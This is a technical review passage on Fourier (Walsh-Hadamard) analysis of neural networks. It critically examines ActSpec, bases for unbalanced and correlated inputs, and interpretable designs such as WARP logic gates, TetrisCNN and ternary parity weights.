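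The researchers varied dropout in a hidden layer of an MNIST network. Dropout is a training technique that randomly switches off neurons so that the network can't rely on any one of them. With more dropout, ActSpec returned smaller sets of neurons and found more redundancy. Both findings fit the idea that dropout makes a network store the same information in several places. But they aren't independent, because the filter rejects redundant neurons, so more redundancy leads to smaller sets.

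The largest test used RoBERTa, a language model further trained to recognise emotions in sentences. ActSpec found sets of up to four neurons in layer 10. For 6,400 sentences, Reing and colleagues then set the active neurons in these sets to 0 and the inactive ones to their mean activation. In 32.4% of cases, changing at least one of the sets changed the model's decision. They report no comparison with randomly chosen neurons, so we can't tell whether 32.4% is a lot.

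In 0.96% of cases, changing a whole set of neurons had a different effect from changing a single neuron. For one sentence, changing neuron 700 altered the decision, but changing neurons 436, 700 and 744 together did not. Reing and colleagues describe this as preliminary evidence that the joint state of the neurons matters.

But the neurons' effects could produce the same result just by adding up. Suppose the winning emotion leads by 1, changing neuron 700 lowers the lead by 2, and changing each of the other two raises it by 1. Changing 700 alone then reverses the decision, and changing all three leaves it as it was, even though the neurons don't interact. To detect an interaction, one would have to use the logits to check whether the effect of changing all three together differs from the sum of their separate effects.

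### Does the search keep its guarantee?

The Goldreich-Levin search has a guarantee on the number of samples it needs. Reing and colleagues argue that the guarantee still holds when patterns are drawn from the data, because this is the same, up to a constant factor, as drawing them from the whole cube and getting 0 most of the time. That equivalence holds for a single coefficient, which is an average over individual patterns.

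The search relies on the energies of groups. After j rounds, it estimates each energy from pairs of strings that agree on the last n − j inputs but may differ on the first j. For ActSpec's function, a pair contributes to the estimate only if both strings are in the data. In the first round, the two strings may differ only in the first input. Hardly any two images in a dataset of 784-pixel images are that similar, so almost every pair that contributes is an image paired with itself.

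A string paired with itself contributes f(x)² to every group's energy. If no other pairs exist, all groups have exactly the same energy, and more samples would not help. The search can't drop any group, so the number of groups doubles in every round.

The example with four patterns shows this on a small scale. In the first round, the frequencies with and without input 1 have equal energy, since each half contains four of the eight non-zero coefficients. The first empty groups appear after the second round, when patterns need to match on only the last three inputs. For 100 neurons and 10,000 random patterns, we would expect the first such match when about 26 inputs remain, and by then there would be 2^74, or about 2 × 10²², groups.

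Real patterns resemble one another more than random ones do, so differences between groups should appear earlier. ActSpec returned small, plausible sets in its experiments, but the original guarantee does not explain why. A direct search may be safer if only small sets are of interest. 100 neurons form about 4.1 million sets of up to four, and we can estimate all their coefficients from the same sample.

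### What on and off leave out

ActSpec treats a neuron as on whether its activation is 0.1 or 10. Reing and colleagues report that in all their experiments, no two different lists of the layer's activations had the same on-off pattern, but they don't know how generally this holds.

This is less reassuring than it seems. A layer of 100 neurons has about 10³⁰ possible patterns, so even random patterns would almost certainly all differ across 60,000 images. A unique pattern identifies the layer's state but doesn't necessarily show what the output depends on.

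Suppose the output is the activation of one neuron, which varies between 1 and 10 over the data. The neuron is always on, so ActSpec treats it as a constant and filters it out. Any coefficients ActSpec then finds belong to other neurons whose switching on and off correlates with the size of the first neuron's activation.

### A basis for unbalanced inputs

Instead of changing the function, one can change the basis so that it fits the data. This works well if the inputs are independent but unbalanced. Suppose each input is +1 with probability p. Its mean is μ = 2p − 1 and its standard deviation is σ = 2√(p(1 − p)). *Quantum Advantage in Non-Interactive Source Simulation* (2024) replaces the parity of a set S with

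φ_S(x) = product of (x_i − μ)/σ over all i in S.

Each factor has mean 0 and mean square 1. If S and T differ, the product of φ_S and φ_T contains at least one factor that appears only once. Because the inputs are independent and that factor has mean 0, the whole product has mean 0. The new functions are therefore orthonormal under the unbalanced distribution, and Parseval's identity holds for averages over it. When p = 1/2, the new functions are the ordinary parities. *Improved Lower Bounds for the Fourier Entropy/Influence Conjecture via Lexicographic Functions* (2017) uses a version in which each input has its own probability.

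Take the parity x₁x₂ and p = 0.9, so that μ = 0.8 and σ = 0.6. Substituting x_i = 0.8 + 0.6φ_{i} gives

x₁x₂ = 0.64 + 0.48φ_{1} + 0.48φ_{2} + 0.36φ_{1,2}.

With balanced inputs, the pair accounts for all of this function's variance, but here the single inputs account for 78% of it. This is because x₂ is +1 in 90% of cases, so flipping x₁ nearly always changes the output in the same direction. How much a network relies on interactions therefore depends on the data as well as on the network. The same basis could also allow masking experiments to mask each word with a probability of 10% instead of 50%, which would keep the masked prompts closer to the intact one.

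*Learning DNF through Generalized Fourier Representations* (2025) notes that the functions in the new basis lack some properties of parities because they are not "group characters". The product of two parities is another parity, but the square of φ_{i} is 1 − (2μ/σ)φ_{i}. The bucket methods depend on repeated signs cancelling, so they don't carry over directly. The Goldreich-Levin search still works because its energy estimates need only perpendicular functions and independent inputs.

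### Inputs that depend on one another

The bits of a one-hot code and the neighbouring pixels of an image are far from independent. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2025), in *Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition*, propose a basis for any distribution:

ψ_S(x) = χ_S(x) / (2^|S| · P_S(x)),

where P_S(x) is the probability that the inputs in S have the same values as in x. If all strings are equally likely, P_S(x) is 2^−|S| and ψ_S is the ordinary parity.

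If every string can occur, ψ_S is perpendicular to every function h that uses only some of the inputs in S. When we average ψ_S · h over the data, the probability P_S of each combination of values for the inputs in S cancels the P_S in the denominator. This leaves the plain average of χ_S · h over all these combinations, which is zero because flipping an input in S that h doesn't use reverses the sign. A term for a pair therefore contains only what single inputs can't explain.

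However, functions for overlapping or separate sets are generally not perpendicular. If x₁ and x₂ are balanced and their product averages 0.8, the function x₁ + x₂ has variance 3.6, although its squared coefficients add up to 2. Energy is then not the sum of separate contributions, and keeping the largest coefficients is not always best. Adjusting the functions one after another can make them perpendicular, as *Gram-Schmidt Methods for Unsupervised Feature Extraction and Selection* (2023) describes, but the result depends on the order.

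A more serious problem is that the expansion is no longer unique if some strings never occur. If x₁ and x₂ are always equal in the data, they describe the same output equally well. Ferrere and colleagues (2025) choose among such descriptions by penalizing the coefficients. Their 2026 method, which handles categories without one-hot encoding, goes through the basis functions from low degree to high and keeps each one only if the earlier ones can't reproduce it on the data.

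This second procedure, applied to the four patterns from ActSpec, keeps the constant, x₁, x₂ and x₃, then stops because four rows allow only four independent functions. It gives x₃ as the description of the output, which is much better than a list of eight frequencies. But the description would have been x₄ if x₄ had come first.

Ferrere and colleagues report that single and pairwise terms give an R² of 0.93 for networks trained on the Entacmaea protein. The data cover the whole cube evenly, so these are ordinary parity coefficients. Terms of the same degrees fitted to the measurements themselves gave only 0.87, which suggests that the network is somewhat simpler than the protein or has smoothed out some noise. For GB1, with 149,361 measured variants, the R² was 0.66, so the fitted terms leave about a third of the network's variance on real proteins unexplained.

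In their 2026 paper, Ferrere and colleagues apply their method to a network that recognises black-and-white MNIST digits, using the probability of a 3 as the output. The 674 terms for single pixels gave an R² of 0.54, and it took 10,000 terms to reach 0.86. They measured R² on the same 60,000 images they used to determine the coefficients. A least-squares fit with 10,000 terms would explain about a sixth of the variance in 60,000 random numbers, so the R² on new images could be noticeably lower.

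## Can a network be built with its coefficients in view?

The methods described so far either recover coefficients from a finished network or push an ordinary network towards a sparse spectrum during training. A third option is to design the network so that we can read its coefficients directly. The simplest such design would be a weighted sum of all parities, with the coefficients as trainable weights. With 100 inputs, it would need 2^100 weights, or about 79 million if it included only parities of up to five inputs. Three designs from 2026 avoid this by making only small parts of the network readable.

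### Gates with four coefficients

A logic network consists of gates such as AND and OR instead of neurons that add up weighted inputs. Chips can run it very quickly because it needs no multiplication. But an AND gate can't change gradually into an OR gate, so gradient descent has nothing to adjust. *WARP Logic Neural Networks* solves this by representing each gate with its Walsh-Hadamard coefficients, which can change continuously during training.

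If −1 stands for true and +1 for false, every gate with inputs u and v has the form

g(u, v) = θ₀ + θ₁u + θ₂v + θ₃uv.

| Gate | θ₀ | θ₁ | θ₂ | θ₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | −1/2 |
| OR | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| copy of u | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Of the 16 possible gates, eight have four coefficients of size 1/2, like AND, and the other eight have a single coefficient of size 1. The paper's text mistakenly gives OR's coefficients for AND, but its table of gates is right.

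During training, the four coefficients can be any real numbers, and an S-shaped function turns g into the probability that the output is true. After training, the researchers round each gate by computing g for the four possible input pairs and keeping only the signs. For example, the coefficients 0.9, 0.7, 0.2 and −0.6 give the values 1.2, 2.0, 1.0 and −0.6. Only the last value, where both inputs are true, is negative, so the gate becomes an AND.

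By Parseval's identity, this rule also picks the gate whose coefficients are closest to the trained ones. Rounding can still change the coefficients noticeably. In the example, it raises the coefficient of v from 0.2 to 0.5, so the rounded values are the ones that describe what the finished network does.

### Size, accuracy and training cost

An earlier method, differentiable logic gate networks, learns a separate weight for every possible gate. It uses 16 weights for two inputs and 2^64 for six, whereas WARP uses 4 and 64. But a gate's truth table also has 4 or 64 entries, so the reduction comes from removing redundant weights, not from using parities.

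For an image filter with 16 inputs, WARP uses five four-input gates with 80 weights in total, while the earlier method uses 15 two-input gates with 240. On CIFAR-10, the WARP filters reached slightly higher accuracy but took longer to train. The researchers say that the accuracy lost in rounding currently keeps these filters from scaling efficiently to deeper networks. In other tests, adding random noise to the gates during training reduced this loss.

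The paper reports most accuracies only as curves. On JSC, a particle-physics dataset, a small network reached about 70% accuracy with five bits per measured feature when it also learned the thresholds that turn measurements into bits. It needed about 20 bits with thresholds based on the distribution of the data, so the improvement came from learning the thresholds and has little to do with the spectrum.

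It is also unclear how much the coefficients themselves help training. In a deep network for CIFAR-10, WARP learned faster than a method that trains the entries of each gate's truth table, and that method failed completely with four or six inputs per gate. But for two-input gates, the paper attributes the difference to how WARP is initialized, with each gate mostly copying one of its inputs. The researchers have not yet tested WARP on the hardware it is meant for.

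### Two layers of gates

Even if we can read every gate, we may not be able to read the network's spectrum. Suppose the first layer computes p = x₁ AND x₂ and q = x₃ AND x₄, and the second layer computes p XOR q. The XOR gate has one coefficient, so the output is

pq = (1 + x₁ + x₂ − x₁x₂)(1 + x₃ + x₄ − x₃x₄)/4.

Multiplying out the brackets gives 16 terms with coefficients of size 1/4, one for every possible frequency. With 32 inputs, we can join 16 such ANDs with 15 XORs. The individual gates have 79 non-zero coefficients in total, while the network as a whole has about 4.3 billion, all of size 1/65,536.

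Composing gates can also make the spectrum sparser. Let p = x₁ OR x₂ and q = NOT (x₁ AND x₂), and let the second layer compute p AND q. Each of the three gates has four coefficients of size 1/2. But the output is true exactly when one of the two inputs is true, so the network computes x₁x₂, which has a single coefficient of 1.

In this second network, even the last gate's coefficients are partly arbitrary. They are averages over all four combinations of p and q, but p and q are never both false. On the three combinations that do occur, an AND gate gives the same output as −pq. Training could therefore produce either gate without changing what the network computes, even though AND has four nonzero coefficients and −pq has only one.

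A network of such gates can encode any Boolean formula, so its exact spectrum is hard to compute in general. Shallow networks are an exception, because a two-input gate in the fourth layer depends on at most 16 of the network's inputs, and 65,536 evaluations give its exact spectrum. A gate in the sixth layer can depend on up to 64 inputs, which is far too many for this method, and the paper's network for handwritten digits has six layers. Reading the gates one by one isn't practical either, since the smaller of the two CIFAR-10 networks has 12,000 gates in each layer.

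### Averaged products of spins

TetrisCNN, a network by Cybiński and colleagues, takes as input snapshots from quantum simulators, in which physicists arrange atoms in a grid and make them behave like a model magnet. Each snapshot records every atom's spin along a chosen direction, X or Z, as +1 or −1.

The network has five branches, one for each shape that fits in a 2×2 square: a single atom, two neighbours, a diagonal pair, three atoms in an L, and the full square. Each branch applies the same small network at every position and rotation of its shape and averages the results. For two neighbours with spins s and t, the small network can only compute

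c₀ + c₁s + c₂t + c₃st,

since every function of two spins has this form. Averaging over positions turns s and t into the average spin, apart from small effects at the edges of the grid, and st into the average product of neighbours. In a row of spins + + − +, for example, the average spin is 1/2 and the average product of neighbours is (1 − 1 − 1)/3 = −1/3.

This expansion is exact for every snapshot, so it doesn't matter that real snapshots look very different from random strings. It is also short because it uses the symmetry of the grid. On an 8×8 grid, the average product of neighbours is a sum of 112 parities, each with coefficient 1/112, which the expansion writes as one term.

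During training, a penalty on the branch outputs suppresses unneeded branches. The penalty is much stronger for larger shapes. A small ordinary network then maps the remaining outputs to a decision.

### What the correlators revealed

In both experiments, the researchers changed the conditions over time to take the atoms from one phase to another. Five methods that need no labels had already estimated when the snapshots changed most. Cybiński and colleagues trained TetrisCNN to distinguish snapshots taken before this moment from those taken after it.

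The first experiment used an 8×8 grid of atoms to simulate the Ising model, in which neighbouring spins eventually point in opposite directions. TetrisCNN classified 99.14% of the validation snapshots correctly, and only the single-atom branch remained. The network classifies a snapshot by whether its average Z spin exceeds 0.387, the value when about 69% of the atoms are in one of the two states.

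Almost all the atoms start out in the same state, and this rule shows that the labels mark the gradual loss of that alignment, which the network detects at around 1.1 microseconds. The transition to alternating spins comes later, at roughly 2.6 to 3.2 microseconds according to calculations for similar grids, and none of the five methods found it. Someone who saw only the 99% accuracy could easily have believed that the network had detected this transition.

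The second experiment simulated the XY model on 6×7 atoms, and the accuracy was 93.54%. Three branches survived, and the boundary between the two classes is approximately

0.68m² + 0.21m + C₁ − 0.81C₂ + 0.35 = 0,

where m is the average X spin, and C₁ and C₂ are the average products of Z spins for neighbours and diagonal pairs. The term m² is closely related to the quantity that physicists already use to identify this phase. But it contributes little to the accuracy. A network that saw only X measurements reached 70.28%, compared with 91.19% for one that saw only Z measurements.

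The experiment starts from a checkerboard of Z spins, where C₁ is −1 and C₂ is +1, so the network may mostly be measuring how much of that pattern is left, much as in the Ising case.

Composition matters here too. Each branch covers only a 2×2 square, but the m² term squares the average of 42 spins, which produces a product for each of the 861 pairs of atoms, however far apart they are. The final formula is a fit to the network's decisions, unlike the expansion of each branch, which is exact. A quadratic formula in the branch outputs matches 99.84% of the decisions, and the version above also replaces each output with its main correlator.

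The restrictions reduced accuracy only slightly on these data. For the XY model, suppressing a branch for 4×4 squares lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, as did treating all rotations of a shape alike. Without a strong penalty, many other combinations of branches work about equally well, so the remaining terms are a simple and sufficient description, but not the only one.

The researchers find the coefficients by regression on the branch outputs and consider this computationally demanding beyond 3×3 squares, because a 4×4 square contains 57,856 different patterns. But with one measurement direction, 16 spins have only 65,536 settings, so one could instead run the branch's small network on all of them and apply the fast transform.

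### Parities with weights of −1, 0 and 1

*Differentiable Logic Synthesis*, by Pavlov, represents a whole function as the sign of a sum of parities, each with a weight of −1, 0 or 1. The main tests cover all 16 functions of two inputs, ten functions of three inputs and ten of four, such as majority and parity. For all of these, Pavlov found weights that give the right output on every combination of inputs. An exhaustive search also found suitable weights for all 65,536 functions of four inputs.

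Gradient descent found the weights for basic two-input functions such as AND and XOR. With three inputs, it reached an average accuracy of only 76%, so Pavlov tried all 6,561 combinations of weights instead. With four inputs, he computed the exact spectrum from the truth table, rounded it, and corrected the remaining errors with a random search.

A manuscript of *Differentiable Logic Synthesis* in a journal's template describes each learned coefficient as the correlation of the function with a parity. This is true of Walsh-Hadamard coefficients but not of these weights, which only have to give the right sign. For majority of three bits, the paper lists the weights

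−1 + x₂ + x₃ − x₁x₂x₃.

The term x₁ is missing, although its coefficient in the majority function is as large as those of x₂ and x₃. The sum is 0 on three of the eight strings, so the formula works only if 0 counts as +1. The weights listed for the OR of three inputs give a sum of 0 on seven of the eight strings.

The results for 16 inputs are weak. With parities of degree three or less, the best method reached 86% on majority, and only when it was given the fact that the function is symmetric in its inputs. Giving each single input a weight of 1 would be right on every string without a tie. Pavlov also built a 64-bit adder that made no errors in 6.5 million random tests, but he assembled it by hand from three-input functions.

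### Which design taught anyone something?

| | WARP | TetrisCNN | Ternary weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readable part | gates with 2 to 6 inputs | shapes of up to 4 atoms | functions of up to 4 inputs |
| What is exact | coefficients of each rounded gate | expansion of each branch | output on every string, but not the coefficients |
| What it gives up | accuracy in rounding, and training speed with larger gates | about one percentage point for each restriction tested, and distant patterns within a branch | size, since training already struggles with three inputs |
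| What a person learned | nothing about the data, since the tests measure accuracy | the Ising labels mark the wrong transition | nothing new, since the functions were known |

TetrisCNN probably succeeded because few terms survived and physicists already knew what they meant. A 2×2 square has only a few possible correlators, so a direct regression on them might have found similar rules without a neural network. For the XY data, a linear classifier using only C₁ and C₂ already matches about 96% of the network's decisions.
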